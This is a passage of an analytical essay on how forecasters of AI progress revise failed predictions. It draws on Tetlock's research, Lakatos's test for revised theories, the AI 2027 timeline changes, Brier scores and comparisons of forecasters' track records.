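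Kelly's case is strongest on recruitment, where much of the evidence comes from the psychologists' own notes, and weaker on what the followers privately believed. Laughead and his wife never formally recanted, so Kelly has to infer their loss of faith from their later silence about the prophecy. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly replies in the paper that they had believed in aliens before they met Martin. Both can be right, since the followers seem to have kept their worldview after giving up the prophecy.

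Kelly reports that later researchers who looked for the same effect in Pentecostal, Baha'i and Jehovah's Witness groups generally found less enthusiasm or less recruiting after a failure. Some scholars of religion still think most groups survive a failed prophecy, but surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that fall apart. Kelly found that, of five groups one influential review listed as survivors, two had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members.

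The book has influenced people who forecast AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" relied on it, as a reader notes in a LessWrong post about Kelly's paper. Yudkowsky argues that doubters leave a group after a failure, so those who stay are more convinced on average. If five members are 90% sure and five are 50% sure, the average is 70%. Once the doubters leave, it is 90%, although nobody has become surer. Martin's group is no longer evidence for this, because its core members left too, but the arithmetic is sound, so an outsider who meets a very confident group after a failed forecast should find out who has left.

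The 1956 study therefore gives little reason to expect committed forecasters to hold their beliefs more firmly after a failed prediction. They are more likely to give up the date and keep the beliefs behind it. This can be reasonable, since a missed prediction of AGI in 2027 would be weak evidence about whether AGI is possible.

### How political experts defended their misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political experts, and early on became interested in their excuses for failed predictions. In the 1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither side expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's. Tetlock recalls in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that nearly everybody felt vindicated anyway.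 Conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

Tetlock then followed experts' reactions in real time, as he describes in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. Experts who had been wrong could defend themselves by saying that the predicted event almost happened, that only the timing was off, that it could still happen, or that the forecast had depended on conditions that were never met. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed to the failed coup of August 1991, which they thought might have succeeded with more competent plotters.

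Experts used these defences unevenly, a pattern Tetlock summed up in the title of a 1998 article, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Near failures seldom made experts less confident when their predictions came true, though they should have if near misses are a good reason to stay confident after a failed prediction.

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* measures how much experts revised their beliefs after learning the outcomes of events they had forecast. Beforehand, the experts estimated how probable an outcome would be if their own view was right and if a rival view was right. Tetlock used the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, to calculate how much each expert should revise. After a failed prediction, the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, made about three fifths of the revision their own estimates implied. Hedgehogs,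 who explain most things through one big idea, made about a fifth of the revision theirs implied.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and something happens that she had thought 20% likely if she was right and 60% likely if her rival was. The event was a third as likely on her view as on her rival's, so by Bayes' rule her confidence should fall to 57%. If she makes three fifths of that change, she ends at 66%, and if she makes only a fifth of it, she ends at 75%.

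Tetlock accepts that forecasters' defences of their failed predictions are sometimes correct. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%, so anyone who had predicted secession was almost right. Experts who give events an 80% chance should also be wrong one time in five. Both sides of the AI debate can use the same defences.

| Defence | Someone who expected fast progress | Someone who expected slow progress | What would support it |
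|---|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was off | "AGI will come in 2030, not 2027" | "The AI boom will still collapse, but later" | Intermediate steps happen in the predicted order |
| The conditions changed | "Governments slowed development" | "The system used a proof checker as well as a language model" | The forecaster named the condition beforehand |
| It was the wrong test | "The survey missed a real change in opinion" | "Benchmarks don't measure useful work" | A better test, chosen before the result, agrees |

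### A test for revised forecasts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that scientists can nearly always save a theory from a failed prediction by changing some other assumption, so doing this is not a fault in itself. He called a revision progressive if it predicts something new that is later confirmed, and degenerating if it only accounts for the failure.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, for example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Le Verrier was a respected astronomer who defended Newton's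 theory in the same way both times, so an outsider could tell the good revision from the bad one only by what the telescopes found.

An outsider can apply this to a moved date in the following steps:

1. Find the original forecast. Note the milestone, the probability, and whether the year was the most likely one or the median.
2. Find out why it moved: new evidence, a corrected error or a changed definition.
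3. Look for something the new forecast predicts in the next year or so that the old forecast, or a rival's, does not.
4. Check whether it happened before reading the forecaster's own account of how things went.
5. Keep the old forecast on the record, and judge it as well as the new one.

The test has limits. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) questions whether philosophers' ideas about research in the hard sciences, including Lakatos's, apply to psychology. AI forecasting is even less like astronomy, because a new date may express a hunch and predict nothing else. The article also criticizes these philosophers for neglecting the harm of ignoring findings that refute a theory. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating theory might recover, but someone choosing a career based on a forecast usually can't wait for that the way a physicist can.

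### What happened to the dates in AI 2027

The scenario's date was already out of date when it was published. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that his median later moved to 2028.

The table shows the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, which here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the April dates are approximate.

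| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The model published with AI 2027 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, evidence that AI slowed programmers down, and a conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
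| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and the success of coding agents |

The dates moved slightly earlier again in August 2026, and the forecasters brought them forward in November after METR's study of Anthropic.

Newspapers made the 2025 delay look larger than it was. Several compared the scenario's most likely year with the new model's median, and some treated results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years. It had moved much further in the other direction before it made headlines, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

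These revisions do only moderately well on Lakatos's test, because the dates have mostly followed the evidence and have not yet predicted much of it. The forecasters gave specific reasons for the revisions and moved their dates both earlier and later, which people only making excuses for lateness would not do. But the later dates failed their first check. Within about four months of publishing the new model, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected, and in November it again exceeded their expectations.

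The AI 2027 scenario itself has done better, because it described checkable events on the way to AGI. It titled early 2026 "Coding Automation", and by that February Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion, nine months after its release. AI 2027 also predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion, so that forecast was too low. Overall, Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

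The forecasters made that estimate themselves, and it depends on which predictions they include. For the August assessment, they disclosed that they had removed old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Removing them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but an outsider grading the whole scenario should include them.

They also listed misses. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects and prioritise computing power by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. They said their biggest error was their prediction of how much AI would matter to the public. Then they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure, because AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier, even though the survey showed no progress. They may well be right, but this is still the "wrong test" defence, and their case would be stronger if they named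 a better survey now and predicted its next result.

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that some company researchers who expected AI to automate AI research soon were "doubling down", and counted this as slight evidence for that prediction. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected such automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen by then. This reasoning has some merit, but company researchers have financial and personal reasons to stand by their predictions, so their persistence adds little evidence beyond their earlier statements.

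### Forecasters who expected too little

People who expect slow AI progress have had more to explain in 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress much sooner, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

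Most readers would have taken "fantasy" to mean that the forecast was close to impossible, though Marcus could say he only meant it was unlikely, since the word doesn't specify a probability. If it meant a 2% chance and Schmidt's view implied 40%, then the result, if it holds up, favours Schmidt's view by 20 to 1. Confident language gets a critic attention, so a critic who uses it should lose more credibility after a miss.

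The result doesn't refute Marcus's wider doubts about current AI, just as a missed date doesn't refute the expectation of AGI. He could reasonably argue that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof. On Lakatos's test, this defence would be progressive if Marcus also named important tasks without automatic checking, predicted that AI would still fail at them by a certain date, and turned out to be right. If he instead decided afterwards that mathematics had never required real intelligence, he would only be adjusting his view to fit the failure. His bet with Miles Brundage fixes ten difficult tasks and a deadline, so he can't revise either later.

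Todd has published a more complete revision. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He found two causes for his slow forecasts:

- AI had improved faster since 2024, and he had placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster progress did not last.
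- He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake matters a lot at low scores. Someone who adds two points a year to a score of 4% expects 8% after two years, while someone who doubles it each year expects 16%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This looks like a progressive revision, but he judged his own accuracy and identified the mistakes after AI had exceeded several of his forecasts.

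Lifland once underestimated AI progress as well. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he thought people in AI and AI safety were "biased toward / selected for short timelines". In July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, he moved his median to about 2050. By the end of 2024 it was 2032. He was right that selection made those people's agreement less informative, but he seems to have treated it as a reason to expect long timelines.

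He also says that in 2024 he moved his median forecast from 2038 to 2035, at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, but if just being around them can move a median by three years, an outsider should give such a revision less weight than one that follows a failed prediction.

Some forecasters with long timelines have no reason to shorten them when AI does better on a benchmark than forecast. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains, a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think those gains are weak evidence of when AI will match humans. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. The position is coherent, but forecasters who hold it should name the results that would change their minds,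 because otherwise no test score can count against them.

### Frequent revision

It is usually good to revise a forecast often. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2020) found that people who update their beliefs in small increments forecast better. That evidence came from tournament questions, which are resolved by a deadline, whereas a forecaster who keeps moving the predicted date of AGI can go decades without the forecast being tested.

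A forecaster can also predict later and later dates without being dishonest. If she always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year, her median arrival date will always be about six and a half years away. In 2025 she will say 2031, and if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, she will say 2041. She will sound as if she is making excuses, even though her yearly estimate hasn't changed.

Her forecast is still exposed to failure, because each quiet year counts against it. Compare her with a sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance each year:

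| Years without AGI | Probability on her view | Probability on the sceptic's view | Ratio in the sceptic's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 2.6 |

One year gives an outsider almost no evidence, but ten years would be moderate evidence for the sceptic. An outsider can see this only by keeping the forecaster's old forecasts, because the latest one will always have a date that hasn't failed yet.

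Forecasters may also shift a prediction by a few months without having learned anything about AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then reconsidered and put them close to Lifland's, adding, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to refute. If AGI arrives later than predicted and governments or companies have slowed development at all, the forecasters can say that their assumption did not hold. They sensibly made the change because some of them had already been assuming this and others hadn't. They could keep the forecasts testable by saying in advance what counts as a slowdown and roughly how many months it would add.

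The forecasts may also become vaguer when they move later. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it probably would if timelines shortened or stayed the same. It said that if timelines lengthened, the forecasters might become less confident, because the probability would spread over more years. This is because their forecast has computing power and staff growing more slowly in later years. A delay therefore makes the next forecast harder to prove wrong.

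Anthropic has taken a bigger risk by predicting extremely capable AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher expects this prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027. The researcher also complains that some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50% while others sound weaker, so Anthropic could later say that it had only described a possibility. The researcher expects AI to speed up research engineering inside the leading companies by perhaps a factor of two by early 2027, a forecast that readers can also check.

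## Track records of forecasters with different commitments

Many smaller predictions about AI can already be checked, and Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 soon can be too. Outsiders can therefore start to compare what people predicted with what happened, which Goldman suspected might be the best evidence. So far, the people with the least at stake have not made the most accurate forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

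Researchers usually score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. They take the probability someone gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

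| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability they gave | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score, since AI reached gold | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier score if it had not | 0.001 | 0.007 |

Both groups scored badly, though the experts did slightly better. One question isn't enough to tell whose number was better, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Over many similar questions, the experts' figure would score better than the superforecasters' only if more than about 5.5% of the events happened.

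Two honest reviewers who measure how early or late a forecaster's predicted dates were can reach opposite verdicts, depending on which predictions they check. A reviewer can mark a forecast of 2025 wrong on 1 January 2026, but can't mark a forecast of 2054 wrong for decades unless the event comes early. Suppose someone predicts ten milestones for 2025 and ten for 2035, and errs equally often in both directions. By late 2026, four of the first ten still haven't happened, and four of the second ten already have. A reviewer who checks expired deadlines will find four misses, all too optimistic, while one who checks recent breakthroughs will also find four misses, all too cautious.

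There are also few settled questions about AI on which to score forecasters, which Sarma and colleagues count among the field's main weaknesses. Even in the tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers three years later. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a question about a test score in 2030 may mean little by 2028. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two sound almost the same.

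### Who was too slow

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
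|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the other groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
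| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd has commitments of his own. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and in March 2025 he argued at length that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He also sits on the expert panel whose forecasts he compares, and he graded his own forecasts. He admits that they were too slow, but he deserves less credit for this than it seems, because the admission supports his main message that AI is moving fast. He deserves more credit for pointing out that his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or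 employment by now.

The tournament's results support his ranking of superforecasters and experts. Four of its questions on AI have been settled, one about the Olympiad and three about benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. On each question the experts' probability was between two and four times as high. The four results together are not much stronger evidence than one of them, because all four surprises had much the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than expected. Multiplying the four ratios together, which gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, would therefore overstate the evidence for the experts.

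Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. Members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

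The institute's newer project has a shorter track record so far because most of its questions are still open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents forecasts from the project's panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP. Its authors include Tetlock and Narayanan, who hold very different views. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, that would be about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by November 2026.

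On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is also a Millennium Prize problem, and the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). Alpöge published millions of lines of code with it so that a computer could check every step.

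The panel's experts had thought a result like this unlikely so soon, but they came much closer than the AI researchers in the December 2024 survey, part of a series that AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates back to 2016. The researchers' median answer for a problem of this rank was about 2054, 28 years too late. A strict grader might not count the result under the survey's question because Alpöge worked with the AI, which only the panel's question explicitly allowed. But differences in wording typically shift answers to such questions by ten to 15 years, so they probably explain at most half of the error. The researchers knew the technology better than almost anyone and had reasons to make their field look important, yet they were far too pessimistic.

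### How AI 2027 has scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, measure its accuracy by pace. A pace of 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that they are taking twice as long. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated a pace of about 65% for the quantities they could measure, which they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

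At a pace of 65%, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would come only about 13 months late. By that standard, the scenario has been one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, as Todd also concludes. It did badly on some details. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the score rose only from 72% at publication to 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, although the company's 2025 revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

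The overall figure depends heavily on how the graders average. The February estimate weighted each category of prediction equally, and reasonable ways of doing this gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo led with the lower figure because they thought it was the better measure, which is a good sign when people grade their own work. The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised.

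Most of these grades cover ordinary progress in roughly the first year of the AI 2027 scenario, before the events that made it famous. An outsider could reasonably trust its authors more on the next year of coding benchmarks and still not know whether they are right about superintelligence.

### Why company leaders fail the pass-or-fail tests

Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders seems to conflict with lists of their failed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims. By September it had settled five, and only one was a hit. The misses included claims by company leaders Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI) and Sam Altman (OpenAI).

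The original statements were less definite than the list suggests. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, which is compatible with almost any outcome. Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and its fail on the list is justified. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without specifying whose code. By October he said this had come true inside Anthropic and some of its customers, but it wasn't true of programmers in general. Most listeners probably took him to mean programmers in general, and he did little to prevent that interpretation.

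The remaining miss shows how much a verdict can depend on the scoring rule. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would "do better" than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger grades this forecast by the number of radiologists, although the five-year claim was about performance.

| Scoring rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
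| Demand for radiologists fell by 2021 | Miss: their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023 |
| By 2021, AI beat radiologists at a defined task | Hit: in 2020 researchers at Google reported that their system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms |
| By 2021, AI did the whole job better | Miss |

The first rule applies to Hinton because he gave career advice, and anyone who followed that advice would have missed out on a profession with a shortage of staff. But he was partly right about the technology. His main mistake was assuming that a machine that reads scans well would replace radiologists, which depends on hospitals as much as on AI.

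The list's only hit credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting, as part of a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. In their original exchange, Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky did better, with a Brier score of at most 0.71 against at least 0.85 for Christiano (lower is better), but he hadn't committed to saying that it would happen. A pass-or-fail list can't show that a forecaster considered an event unlikely but twice as likely as his opponent did.

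These lists also overrepresent the most publicized claims, which tend to be the most extreme, and include only predictions whose deadlines have passed, so optimists' errors appear first. Three company heads are also a tiny sample. If each had an even chance of being right, all three would still be wrong one time in eight. Todd's rule of thumb, by contrast, counts a prediction that comes true a year late as fairly good. That might be accurate enough for an investor, but not for a student who leaves university because of a six-month forecast.

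The weakest part of Todd's ranking is the placement of company leaders at the top. The expert panel has no separate group for them, so the only evidence for judging them is their public statements, which rarely include probabilities. The placement of superforecasters below AI experts has much better support.

### Why fewer ties did not mean better forecasts

Superforecasters and members of the public have fewer ties to AI than researchers or executives do, and they forecast its progress less accurately. But people who work on AI or worry about it also know more about it, so comparing these groups can't show whether ties or knowledge explains the difference in accuracy.

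A fairer test would compare people with similar knowledge and different ties. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) comes close, and it reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. On this panel, people paid by the AI industry did not predict faster progress than academic economists, or at least not much faster, although their salaries might have been expected to influence them that way.

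The other survey, which opened before the end of 2024, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI found that those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so people's broader views on AI seem to have made little difference on near-term questions.

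Both results suggest that knowledge matters more than commitment for forecasts of this kind. Company leaders may also have benefited from seeing unreleased models, as LEAP's own results hint. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that on the Millennium Prize question, panellists with high forecasts cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, while those with low forecasts ignored or dismissed what companies said. The sceptics had a sensible reason to discount an executive's enthusiasm, but by ignoring it completely they also lost the information in it.

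Inside information can't be the whole explanation, though. The trend-following algorithm had none and did at least as well as individual forecasters in the tournament. Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work at an AI company, came third among the 421 people in the survey. Knowing about next spring's model also helps little with a forecast about 2035.

It is also possible that committed forecasters tend to predict fast change in any field, and that AI happened to advance quickly. The tournament offers a rare chance to test this because it also included questions about green technology, which advanced slowly.

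| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On the climate technology questions, the experts were too optimistic and missed by more than the superforecasters. There were only two questions, and these were not the experts who forecast AI, but the pattern fits the idea that specialists expect their own field to move fast. This habit made specialists more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. An executive who predicts rapid progress every year will be right in some years, but that isn't good evidence of skill. The best sign of skill is correctly predicting which things will move fast and which will move slowly. Todd's forecast of rapid technical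 progress and an almost unchanged economy is one modest example.

The choice of questions also affects who looks accurate. The survey of 421 people shows how much results can vary within one group:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill | 62% | 82% |
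| OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents did very well on mathematics but overestimated how much other people care about AI, which could make them look like enthusiasts. Judging them on either topic alone would be misleading. Even the FrontierMath result depends a lot on timing. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that respondents who answered before the o3 announcement in December 2024 gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 immediately beat. Later respondents knew o3's score and raised their forecasts.

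Participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a similar split, according to an older analysis published by Open Philanthropy. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures. Question writers tend to pick benchmarks that AI still fails, and companies then work hard to improve on them, so benchmark questions may favour forecasters who expect the most progress. Revenue is a better check, since nobody designed it as a test for AI. Even these unusually bullish forecasters guessed only about half the true revenue, so the choice of benchmarks is unlikely to be the only reason cautious forecasters have done badly.

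Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* reports overconfidence both among people who expected a lot from AI and among people who expected little. Carlini asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. They could have given any range, even 0 to 100, but many ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

### How far a good record reaches

Forecasters with good records of predicting benchmark results often go on to predict wars, laws, unemployment or extinction. An outsider then has to decide how much to trust these predictions based on the benchmark record.

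The best test case is Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story he wrote over a weekend in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checks each claim and finds that the technical predictions were mostly right, while the political and cultural ones were mostly wrong.

Kokotajlo predicted that text generators would become chatbots, then learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. He predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024, and he called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. He also expected a large surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological territories (such as one for conservative Christians), and chatbots that changed people's political opinions. These things happened much less than he expected or not at all, and he has said so.

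Nardo's review is unflattering even though it comes from within the AI safety community, and its explanation is plausible. Forecasters can predict computing power by extending a line on a graph, but they can't do this for politics. For years, many experts refused to extend the line for computing power because the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo adds that AI 2027, which took a team many months, is in some ways less precise than the weekend post, partly because it has two endings.

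The division between technology and politics is not always clear. Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction about revenue, an economic matter, came out well, while Hinton's forecast about radiologists sounded technical but depended on hospitals and patients. An outsider assessing a prediction can ask what would have to happen outside the laboratory for it to come true. A forecaster's record of predicting benchmark results is a weaker guide when the prediction depends more on voters, managers or generals.

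A bad record raises the same problem. In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argued that many people gave too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the danger from AI. Garfinkel described a mixed record:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would wipe out humanity by default.
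- In 2001 he thought that his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued confidently that a small project might suddenly overtake the rest of the world, without needing much computing power.

None of the predictions that gave a date came true, and today's leading AI systems come from large companies that spend billions on computing power. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was about 20 when he made the first prediction and had changed his mind long ago. They also objected that Garfinkel had picked out failures and ignored successes, above all that Yudkowsky had worried about AI many years before most experts did.

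Both sides have a point. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology prediction is old, so it is poor evidence of how he reasons now. But it resembles his current view of AI more closely than any benchmark forecast does, because in both cases he reasoned from theory that a sudden new technology would kill everyone by default. His more accurate forecast about the Olympiad is more recent but less similar to that view. An outsider could fairly take the early failures as a reason not to defer to his confidence about extinction, and the later success as a reason to listen to him about how fast AI will improve. Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so a pessimist's record on that question can only contain misses and unresolved predictions.

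In the largest study of whether forecasters' accuracy is linked to their beliefs about catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute divided tournament participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest. With so few questions, the study could have missed a weak link, but it doesn't support claims that good forecasters are more likely to see the danger or to dismiss it.

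The survey of 421 people came somewhat closer to the subject of catastrophe by asking whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cyberattacks, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The respondents worried about AI much more than most people do, and their biggest mistake, on weapons, was to underestimate a danger. However, three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and a rating of what a model could help someone do is very different from an actual attack.

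In an online discussion, one AI safety researcher argued that superforecasters' opinions on AI deserve almost no weight. The researcher accepted several reasons for deferring to someone, including correct arguments, but thought a track record counts only if it comes from exactly the domain in question. Another participant replied that AI's dangers also depend on regulation and how quickly businesses adopt it, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these areas. The reply seems right. By the researcher's standard, AI safety researchers have no track record on extinction either, so any case for deferring to them on it has to rest on something else, such as their arguments.

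The same uncertainty now applies to AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of them equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how quickly their accuracy falls on less traditional ones, such as what would follow if a particular party won. Researchers can ask an AI system thousands of questions of every kind and measure where its accuracy drops, but they can't do that with a human forecaster, who may make only a few dozen checkable predictions about AI in a career.

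More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

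## Weighing the source against the argument

Track records don't help much in judging the largest claims about AI, so outsiders have to consider the arguments too. Some people think that only the argument matters and that asking who is making it is a distraction. Others think laypeople aren't qualified to judge an expert's argument and will just pick whichever one sounds better.

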